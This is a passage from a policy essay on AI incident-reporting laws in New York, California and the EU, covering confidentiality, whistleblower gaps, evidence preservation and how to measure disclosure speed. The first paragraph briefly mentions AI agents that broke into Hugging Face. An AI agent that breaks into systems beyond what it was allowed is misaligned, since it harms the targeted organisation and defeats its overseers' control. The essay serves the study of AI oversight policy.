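New York's law also makes reporting less risky. It gives victims no right to sue over a missing report, and a developer that reports an incident may still argue that another company caused it. New York and California both exempt the reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's legislators and governor may receive them, but possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. Denmark's experience suggests that confidentiality encourages people to report. Confidentiality would not have helped Hugging Face, though, because it needed to know whose agents had broken in and could not have requested OpenAI's reports.

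Employees and outside evaluators could tell the authorities about incidents that a company conceals. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the California law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so an organisation like METR would take a risk by reporting a client. It is also unclear what the state will do with the reports it receives.

European law does more to preserve evidence. After reporting, a provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. It would make sense to combine this with Denmark's approach. An early notice to the regulator and to any company at risk should not count as an admission of fault, and hiding evidence should increase the damages a company pays.

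### Before-and-after data

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to deliver its first public summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. The summary will combine the incidents and leave out names. No equivalent reports exist from before the law, so even a complete summary could not show whether disclosure had become faster.

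The reporting form may also omit the date the developer discovered the incident. SB 53 requires the form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, and New York has copied its list of required contents. Without the discovery date, officials cannot check whether a company met its deadline, and researchers cannot tell slow detection from slow disclosure. Researchers also need to know when the fault began and when the company told the people affected.

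To tell whether a law speeds up disclosure, researchers would need to know how quickly companies disclosed problems before and after it took effect, and how quickly similar companies outside the law did so. American states adopted data breach laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states in a 2011 study. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, but they did not measure how quickly companies disclosed breaches. California and New York will be harder to compare because their AI laws apply to largely the same developers.

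Researchers could better test the effect of a reporting duty in Europe. For eight months from December 2027, the duty in Article 73 will cover stand-alone high-risk systems but not yet AI in products such as lifts and toys. If companies in both groups recorded their delays from early 2027, researchers could check whether disclosure became faster only where the duty applied. They could also check whether companies detected faults sooner, which would show whether the duty had improved monitoring as well as reporting.

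Delays vary widely, so the study would need many incidents. If about two-thirds of delays are within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one, each group would need about 66 incidents before the change and 66 after it for the study to detect that delays had halved. Serious incidents may be too rare for that, but near misses might be common enough.
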